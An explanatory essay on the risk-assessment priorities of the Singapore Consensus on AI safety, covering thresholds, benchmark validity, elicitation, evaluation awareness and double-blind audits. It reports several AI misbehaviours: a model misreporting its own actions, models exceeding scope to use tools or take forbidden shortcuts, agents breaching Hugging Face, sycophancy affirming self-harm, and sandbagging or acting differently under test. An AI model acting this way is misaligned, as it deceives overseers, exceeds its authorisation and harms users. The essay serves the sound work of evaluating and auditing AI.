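# Risk assessment research priorities in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety

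## What does the Singapore Consensus ask of research on AI risk?

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is an agenda of open scientific problems in AI safety. Researchers from universities, AI companies and government institutes developed it around two conferences in Singapore, in April 2025 and May 2026. The first edition appeared on 8 May 2025, according to a notice from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed in July 2026.

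Both editions of the Singapore Consensus begin with a chapter on risk assessment, which means finding out how severe and how likely a potential harm is. Risk assessment comes first because decisions about building and releasing AI systems depend on it. The Singapore Consensus calls for better ways to measure what AI systems can do and tend to do, and to anticipate their effects on society. It also calls for outsiders to be able to check developers' claims about their own systems.

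### How the document came about

In 2025 a committee of eight experts, including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep learning pioneer, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, drafted the Singapore Consensus. They took much of their material from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey chaired by Bengio and backed by dozens of governments. They also used existing lists of research priorities, including some from AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented in writing and in person, and the committee revised the text several times to bring out the points most participants could accept.

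The 2026 edition came about in much the same way, with a steering committee of 14 and more than 100 participants from 13 countries. IMDA, the Singaporean government agency that convened the meeting, says on its event page, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, that growing misuse and the expected spread of AI agents were reasons for an update. Agents are AI systems that plan and act with little human oversight. The list of contributors is unusual for a field with so much commercial and national rivalry, because it includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as people from the British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes for AI safety.

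The agenda covers only technical research, not policy research. It deals with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do or adapt to a wide range of tasks, so it excludes self-driving cars.

Leaving out policy is a bigger limitation than it may seem, because the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus questions whether science is the main bottleneck. It notes that some prominent incidents of the preceding year were of kinds that researchers had predicted and had known for years how to mitigate. Better measurement would not have prevented those incidents, because the remedies were already known and market incentives alone did not get them into use. On child safety, the 2026 edition calls the science "comparatively mature" and identifies standardisation and adoption as the obstacle.

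### From a measurement to a decision

Nobody can observe the risk of a future disaster directly, so a developer needs a key risk indicator, a measurable sign such as a test score. The developer compares the indicator with a risk threshold, a level of risk at which it must take a specified action, such as adding a safeguard or holding the model back. In both editions, the Singapore Consensus gives the example of a system that can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks. A developer that finds this ability in its tests may have to treat the risk as unacceptable.

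OpenAI went through these steps in public in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks, includes a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

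The indicators came from several tests of a model named GPT-6 Astra. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a standardised set of tasks that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. That score may only reflect answers leaked into the training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and, in a hardened operating system, went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

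OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The first condition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but the tests that OpenAI describes covered a handful of targets. OpenAI had to use judgement to generalise from those targets to many systems, because no score could justify that step.

OpenAI began delaying Astra before it reached that conclusion. Once early evidence suggested that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold, the company held back parts of the model's development and release while it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can halt unauthorised activity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported at the start of September that selected organisations would get Astra first and paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days, with the strongest cyber abilities still restricted.

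On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. This time the problem was the model's propensities (what it tends to do) rather than its capabilities (what it can do). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, gives the explanation of Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had done poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people want, and it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. However, it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks unaided.

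This is the strongest recent example of an assessment changing what a developer did, since OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of it. It is a weaker example of a threshold. The two conditions for Critical cyber capability are public, but the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed is less clear. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and Jain's reported remarks include no number for that bar. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the next model clears it.

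The reversal was also quick, coming four weeks after OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it kept within its authorised scope. OpenAI had built a test that offered models a forbidden shortcut, after AI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the shortcut in 56% of trials, but Astra never did. The next version got worse at two things, including staying in scope, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing among the checks for internal deployment, the stage before outside customers get a model.

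AI companies can revise the risk thresholds they set for themselves. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. The 2026 edition notes that some companies have revised their safety frameworks after crossing earlier thresholds or when regulations took effect. A revision may correct a poorly chosen threshold, or it may loosen one just as it starts to constrain the company. Both editions call for research on thresholds, and the 2026 edition asks for practical ways to determine when a model's capabilities pose an unacceptable risk in a given use.

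### Why rivals might share thresholds

The Singapore Consensus says that competitors could develop carefully defined risk thresholds together. These thresholds are its first example of an "area of mutual interest", meaning knowledge that a company or country has reason to share even with its rivals. It draws an analogy to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for the same customers but still collaborate on safety information and standards. It argues that an AI accident would likewise damage everyone, because a few high-profile incidents anywhere can turn the public against a technology worldwide. The 2026 edition cites nuclear energy and the space shuttle as precedents.

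The same argument applies to some test results. A company that discovers that a new system could help criminals worldwide may want to warn other developers so they can guard against it. But the 2025 edition warns that methods for eliciting *more* dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, since anyone who learns how to bring out a model's full ability to plan an attack could use the same method to get a plan. The matching passage of the 2026 edition lacks this warning, though that edition's summary makes a broader exception for sensitive intellectual property.

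The analogy works well for sharing information, since telling a rival where one's threshold lies reveals little about how to build a model. It works less well for acting on the threshold, because a developer that stops loses time to one that does not. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was pausing some work on its models, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Axios added that the two companies might end up on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence about Astra's cyber abilities. Both reasons came from OpenAI's own systems,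 and neither obliged a competitor to act.

A common threshold would spread the burden of stopping more evenly. OpenAI has said in a policy statement that it will work with other leading developers on voluntary standards and advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but this is only one company's intention. The Singapore Consensus can show that sharing thresholds is in rivals' interest, but a research agenda cannot make anyone honour those thresholds.

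### What changed between the editions

The risk assessment chapter had seven topics in 2025 and has five in 2026.

| 2025 edition | Where the topic went in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Audit techniques and benchmarks | System evaluations |
| Dangerous capability and propensity assessment | System evaluations |
| Metrology for AI risk assessment | No section of its own |
| System safety assessment | System safety assessment |
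| Downstream impact assessment and forecasting | Downstream impact assessment, risk analysis and prediction |
| Loss-of-control risk assessment | Loss-of-control risk assessment |
| Secure evaluation infrastructure | Secure evaluation infrastructure |

The main change in this chapter is that "System evaluations" now combines benchmarks, audits and the testing of dangerous capabilities, while metrology, the science of measurement, is no longer listed separately. The authors also moved societal resilience (preparing society for failures and misuse) from the chapter on control into its own chapter, and added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

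The 2026 edition also ties its priorities to events, beginning with cyber misuse. Anthropic had reported that attackers used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025, and a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, proved much more capable at such work. According to the 2026 edition, abilities of this level will probably spread, partly through open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. It calls for harder cyber evaluations and for clearer threat models, which describe how an attacker would actually use AI. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, published less than two months after the new edition, supports the call for harder evaluations.

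Several developers report that their tests "no longer rule out" a high risk of AI misuse for biological weapons. This does not show that a model would help a would-be attacker make more progress. The Singapore Consensus therefore asks for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system.

The Singapore Consensus asks researchers to measure how common sexual deepfakes are and what harm they do to children, and to test whether the safeguards of open-weight models survive attempts to remove them. It cites one estimate that the number of photorealistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025, but doesn't give the underlying counts. It also cites a UNICEF finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes within the past year.

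A developer can compare an indicator with a threshold only for a risk that somebody has thought to measure, and psychological harm can go unmeasured. Chatbots have played a part in suicides, sometimes by encouraging vulnerable people in harmful beliefs and plans. In April 2025, according to the authors, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how sycophantic its GPT-4o model had become, meaning how readily it flattered users and agreed with them. The authors therefore ask for fast, broad screening before release, to catch dangers that the developer does not yet know about.

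### How much agreement is there?

The Singapore Consensus reflects less agreement than its title suggests, though that agreement has some value. Contributors to the 2025 edition gave their views as individuals, so a listed researcher from OpenAI or Google DeepMind does not commit either company to anything. The conclusion of the 2026 edition reports a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledges that not all contributors agree on how to rank them. It also notes that the text was drafted in English and that the contributors represent only some parts of the world. It cites estimates that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and 3.7 billion do not use the internet.

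The procedure also favoured agreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore Conference on AI's page for the 2025 meeting, gives the document's aim as demonstrating "substantial consensus" on important research areas. The drafters looked for points that diverse researchers could accept, which tends to exclude disputed ones. Neither edition's account of the process mentions a vote. Joint drafting mainly shows what attendees at an AI safety conference were willing to leave in the text. A survey in which researchers ranked the areas separately would measure how far they agree.

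The authors don't defend the unranked list at length, but it suits their aims of informing research funding and getting competing companies and governments to work together. A shared list is useful for this even to people who would order it differently. People who find it implausible that AI could escape human control and people who expect it can both support research into how likely it is. *Strengthening global AI Safety* makes a similar case for the 2025 edition, describing it as a common language for international collaboration and a "living document" open to revision. Its authors work for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency behind the meetings, so they are hardly neutral.

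This is less useful to a funder who can pay for only one programme. The 2026 edition helps somewhat by including a guide that sorts the research by policy area and identifies the directions experts judge most urgent in each. It also warns that better evaluations of dangerous capabilities may become critical within months. But it does not say whether a funder should prioritise uplift studies or secure facilities for outside auditors.

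## How well can AI capabilities and tendencies be measured?

Current tests can rank AI models and track their progress, but they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, and they give only a rough idea of how often a model will misbehave in use. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) treats this as a problem of metrology, the science of measurement, and states that tests of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Two laboratories may test the same model differently, repeating a test may give a different score, and the margin of error may be too wide to support a conclusion.

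Better measurement would let developers work with smaller safety margins. Suppose a developer decides that any model scoring 60 or higher on a cyberattack test needs extra safeguards. If the test can be wrong by 20 points, the developer has to add the safeguards at 40 to be cautious, which burdens many models that don't need them. If the test can be wrong by only 5 points, the developer can wait until 55. Repeating a test reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

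In 2026, the Singapore Consensus dropped its metrology section and, with it, the stated aim of precise, repeatable measurement. Research published since the first edition suggests that the field still needs this. Some of the section's questions remain under "System evaluations", which calls for higher-quality, better-documented benchmarks (standardised sets of tasks) with more reproducible results.

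### Three kinds of validity

Validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. The 2025 edition distinguishes three kinds.

A test has internal validity if the score reflects a real ability rather than a quirk of the test. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks, so a score of 38% on that test is no evidence that an agent can book a flight.

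External validity is whether a test result carries over to real use. Many tests of customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer. Caban describes an experiment that compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents looked worse with simulated customers than with real ones on hard tasks, but better on moderately difficult tasks. Switching simulators changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

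Construct validity matters when measuring something abstract, such as reasoning or deception. GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, was presented as a probe of "informal reasoning". But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a low score could come from a weakness in either. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) considers GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths but calls for more care when using its scores to draw conclusions about logical reasoning. Safety concepts such as "harmlessness" are even harder to measure, because researchers often disagree about what they mean.

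These errors can compound. In Caban's illustration, a test loses 30% of its validity through badly chosen tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulation and 25% through faulty scoring, which leaves 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb. He could not quantify the loss from scoring for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined, so their total loss is unknown.

### What reviews of benchmarks found

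Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences for papers that introduced language model benchmarks. After keyword and automated screening, 29 experts reviewed the 445 that remained. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. This is a basic omission, because a model that answers 80% of 200 questions correctly has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so a rival's two-point lead may be luck.

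About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. When two reviewers coded the same papers, their agreement averaged only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review. It therefore provides little evidence about the quality of in-house tests like those OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra, which matter most for release decisions.

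Few safety benchmarks also measure risk as engineers define it, by combining severity with likelihood. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, which can count a rude reply and a usable plan for an attack as one failure each. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

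Yu and colleagues also found that 81% of the benchmarks tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, while two looked for wholly unforeseen ones. They describe their counts as indicative because they coded the papers by hand. The 81% is also a weaker criticism of the benchmarks than it may seem, since a fixed set of questions can hardly cover a danger that nobody has imagined. Open-ended exploration is better suited to finding such dangers.

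### High scores and unreliable agents

An average score can hide erratic behaviour. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured such behaviour separately, using ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering. They ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks: GAIA, which covers general assistant work such as web research, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. From τ-bench, they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

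One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency. For each task, they take the share of successful runs, *p*, and calculate (2*p* − 1)², then average the results over all tasks. Two agents that both succeed in 80% of runs can score very differently. If one solves 80% of the tasks every time and always fails the others, its consistency is 1. If the other solves each task in 80% of runs, its consistency is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

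Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Many models still made mistakes when an instruction was merely reworded. However, newer models were better at estimating their chances of success, and the latest ones broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks.

The consistency measure makes the result look bleaker than it is. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so a model that progresses from always failing a task to usually solving it becomes *less* consistent. The measure works this way because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate reliability from capability. They also used only one software set-up per benchmark, and their newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate GPT-6 Astra. Still, the finding about rewording doesn't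 depend on the formula, and it is a concern for anyone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour from a test.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its 50% time horizon (Kwa et al., 2025) is the time humans typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. A one-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

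At first the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months. In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. One reason is the time needed for human comparison. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours each, would require 3,200 hours of work.

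Testers therefore resort to estimates of how long tasks take people. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Even after METR improved its task set, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), suggests that the trend is much more certain than the individual values. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 20 hours could then really be about 9 hours or 46, so a model could have passed a developer's 40-hour threshold when its estimated horizon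 was only half that.

The other difficulty is tasks without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Human evaluators therefore cannot yet rely on models to design new tests as the old ones become too easy.

METR's headline number is also a poor guide to whether a model is reliable enough for safety-critical work, since it describes tasks that the model fails half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human timings are harder to get. It adds that the existing tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and goals that no algorithm can score.

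### Finding dangerous capabilities

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, for example by giving it better instructions, useful software tools and more attempts. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus call for more reliable elicitation and acknowledge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

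Tests can easily miss abilities that a model shows only rarely. If a model solves a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, testers who run it ten times have only about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed. They need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. A patient attacker who can recognise a working answer may need only one success, so a model can be dangerous even if its average score is close to zero.

Other abilities are suppressed, usually because the developer has trained the model to refuse. In an example from the 2025 edition, researchers discovered only after a system's release that it gave bomb-making instructions to users who wrote in Morse code. The 2026 edition cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. Some researchers therefore test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse, or make small changes to a model's internal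 workings to see whether hidden abilities emerge. These methods bring the measured ability closer to the true maximum, but they cannot prove that testers have reached it.

### Measuring tendencies and setting thresholds

One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but a propensity is a frequency, so it depends on which situations the testers choose. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took a forbidden shortcut in 56% of trials, but this was in one test scenario with the usual safeguards off, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would break rules in ordinary office work. Wording matters too. The 2025 edition cites research in which simple changes in experimental design produced very different results about an AI system's values.

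To set a practical threshold, a developer has to get from a failure rate in a test to an amount of harm in the world. Yu and colleagues suggest a step in this direction, which is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rates differed by a factor of about seven. Requests for sexual content are far more common, however. With the paper's inputs, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 91,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 111. (The paper prints a figure equivalent to once in 830 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.)

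Failure rates alone don't measure severity, since one answer about self-harm may do more damage than many sexual ones. Yu and colleagues show how money can serve as a common scale for harms that have a price. They combine a 0.6% failure rate on copyright tests with estimates of usage, lawsuits and damages to calculate a liability of roughly $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. The method works here because courts have put a price on copyright infringement, but there is no comparable record of damages for an AI-assisted pandemic. According to the 2025 edition, such insurance-style calculations can also miss harms that arise when several risks interact.

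### How bad could the worst case be?

The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that a model can do. The 2026 edition gives the example of GPT-4o, whose sycophancy OpenAI's tests reportedly missed. The model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

A model that passes every test can still fail many times in wide use. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

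The calculation generously assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. A thousand variations on the same few prompts provide much less information than a thousand unrelated prompts. Yu and colleagues propose that evaluators treat measured failure rates as lower bounds and add a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. This is sensible, but engineers can base their margins on long experience with steel and concrete, while AI evaluators would have to rely largely on expert judgement, at least for failures that nobody has yet seen.

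### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results do not show how it behaves in deployment.

Suppose the model recognised 900 of the 1,000 clean tests as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 100 would be informative about ordinary use, and 100 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3%, or 300,000 failures in 10 million uses. If the model recognised every test, the results would set no limit on the failure rate. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, and the testers usually can't tell which results to discard.

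Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often stated that it was in a test. According to the 2026 edition, Apollo therefore concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. This does not mean that the model was misaligned, only that Apollo could not tell what its results implied about the model's behaviour outside the tests. Counting such statements probably also understates how often models recognise tests, because a model might recognise one without saying so.

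Evaluation awareness makes some test results less reliable than others. If a model carries out a difficult cyberattack in a test, it has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is more ambiguous because the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Good behaviour is also ambiguous because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Bad behaviour is stronger evidence but not conclusive, because a model might treat an obviously artificial scenario as fiction and act as it never would in real use.

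The 2026 edition recommends that testers remove cues that reveal a test and watch for suspicious behaviour during it. It is unclear how well future models will recognise carefully designed tests. For now, a good result on an alignment test is much more informative when testers can also show that the model probably did not recognise the test.

### What governments' testing institutes have agreed

The Singapore Consensus dropped metrology, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes founded in November 2024, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore,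 the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although researchers at Chinese companies and universities contributed to the Singapore Consensus. China seems unlikely to join soon, because the notice describes American participation partly as a way to "counter authoritarian influence".

The network's joint test of AI agents shows how much results depend on method. *International joint testing exercise*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two strands. In one, led by Singapore, members tested two models for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, using about 1,500 tasks. They had other AI models judge the results and compared those verdicts with human ones. The AI judges disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases and were more lenient in most languages. A developer that relies on such judges could therefore underestimate how often its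 agents misbehave.

In the other strand, led by the UK, members tested two further models on cybersecurity tasks. They found faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. The tasks were still solvable by other means, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. Doubling the limit on the text a model could process and produce per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), led to almost no extra successes. The institutes warn that this may not hold for more capable models, for which a low limit could hide real ability. The exercise covered few models and had limited statistical power, so its lessons about method are more useful than its scores.

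UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should state in advance what a test is for, report their methods so that others can repeat it, check transcripts for errors and give uncertainty estimates. Giving uncertainty estimates would correct the omission that Bean and colleagues found in 84% of benchmark papers. The members left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what evaluators should keep secret, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

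Their first best-practice document followed at a meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, eliciting capabilities and keeping records. Individual institutes also addressed some of the open questions. France's institute suggested that evaluators with limited resources first ask which results would change a decision, and start with quick tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, except for details that could enable misuse or leak test questions into training data.

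Evaluation awareness appears in neither the eight points of agreement nor the list of open questions from February. But the institutes advised after their joint test that realistic tasks might make models less likely to notice that they are in a simulation. They plan to work on best practices for testing agents next.

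## How can outsiders check a developer's risk assessment?

Outsiders can already check some of a developer's claims about risk, but they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. Both editions of the *Singapore Consensus* call for third-party audits, in which an independent body examines a developer's systems, practices or claims. The 2025 edition makes support for such audits one of the three aims of its risk assessment chapter. The 2026 edition adds that outside testing can help organisations decide which AI systems to buy.

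A developer has a conflict of interest when it judges its own model, because a bad result can delay a product that cost billions of dollars. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date. Outsiders also bring expertise that the developer may lack. British and American government institutes have found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers then fixed them.

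### What each side wants to hide

Auditors can learn more from a model's inner workings than from its answers alone. But developers guard a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Developers also have reasons to hide the model's design and training data from competitors, and the details of its safeguards from attackers.

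In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that most proposals for outside testing neglect auditors' need to keep their own information private. Test questions that a developer sees may leak into its training data and inflate a later model's score. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of them. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also contain dangerous information.

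Outside testers may have good reason to hide even the test procedure from the developer. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to recognise the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to weaken their emission controls the rest of the time. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer could cheat without such software, since it usually knows when an outside test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

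Outside evaluators commonly use the developer's API, which lets them send questions to a model on the developer's servers. This protects the model's weights but lets the developer record every question. Some developers offer not to keep the data, but an evaluator may have no way to verify that. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, that lets researchers study a model without seeing its proprietary parts. The model's owner approves each of the researcher's questions, so the software protects the model but doesn't keep the questions private from its owner.

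Letting auditors work in secret has drawbacks. The public cannot judge the quality of a test that nobody else can see, and developers often know best how to test their own models. After an audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and that developers could give evaluators more information. Evaluators might still waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but Bucknall and colleagues consider this acceptable in exchange for independence.

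### How a double-blind test works

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus describe an ideal of double-blind evaluation, in which the auditor cannot directly access the model's parameters (weights) and the developer cannot know exactly which tests the auditor runs. The most practical way to do this so far is to use a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory with keys held inside the chip, so even the machine's owner cannot read it.

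Trask and colleagues set out seven steps for such a test:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the evaluator gathers the test questions and the scoring code.
2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud provider. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software, a code that changes if anyone alters the software. They check that it matches the software they agreed to use.
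4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its real material and may black out secret parts of its code.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code. A program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
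7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

The two sides still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer has kept its secret keys safe and will not collude with the cloud provider. They also rely on the manufacturer for the lowest layers of the chip's software, which are not public. For the layers above, an outsider should be able to rebuild the software from public code and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise the outsider can use the fingerprint to confirm that the software has not changed, but not to learn what it does.

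An early trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, used five rows of test data and GPT-2, a small and long-obsolete model. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported the first double-blind test of a company's proprietary model against another organisation's private benchmark. The test used Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and questions that no model had processed before, from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Staff of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test of the same model with private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

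The trial shows that the method can work between real organisations, but it did not complete the full scheme. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that the team could neither inspect nor restrict to the approved list, so step 6 was incomplete. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild one layer of the software, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. Google was therefore the developer under test, the cloud provider and the verifier, so the test required a lot of trust in the company it was supposed to blind. The same test would be more convincing with a cloud provider that had no stake in the model.

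Speed is a smaller problem, since the encryption slows computation by less than 5%. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. But the model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the largest models would need enclaves that span many machines.

A double-blind test also does not show whether the developer submitted the same model that it sells. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing the signed results in a public register so that users can verify that they are using the model that passed. Even if the questions are hidden from the developer, the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

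### How much access is enough?

The Singapore Consensus leaves open what level of access is appropriate for which evaluation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose an answer with three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send questions and read answers, with minimal background information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
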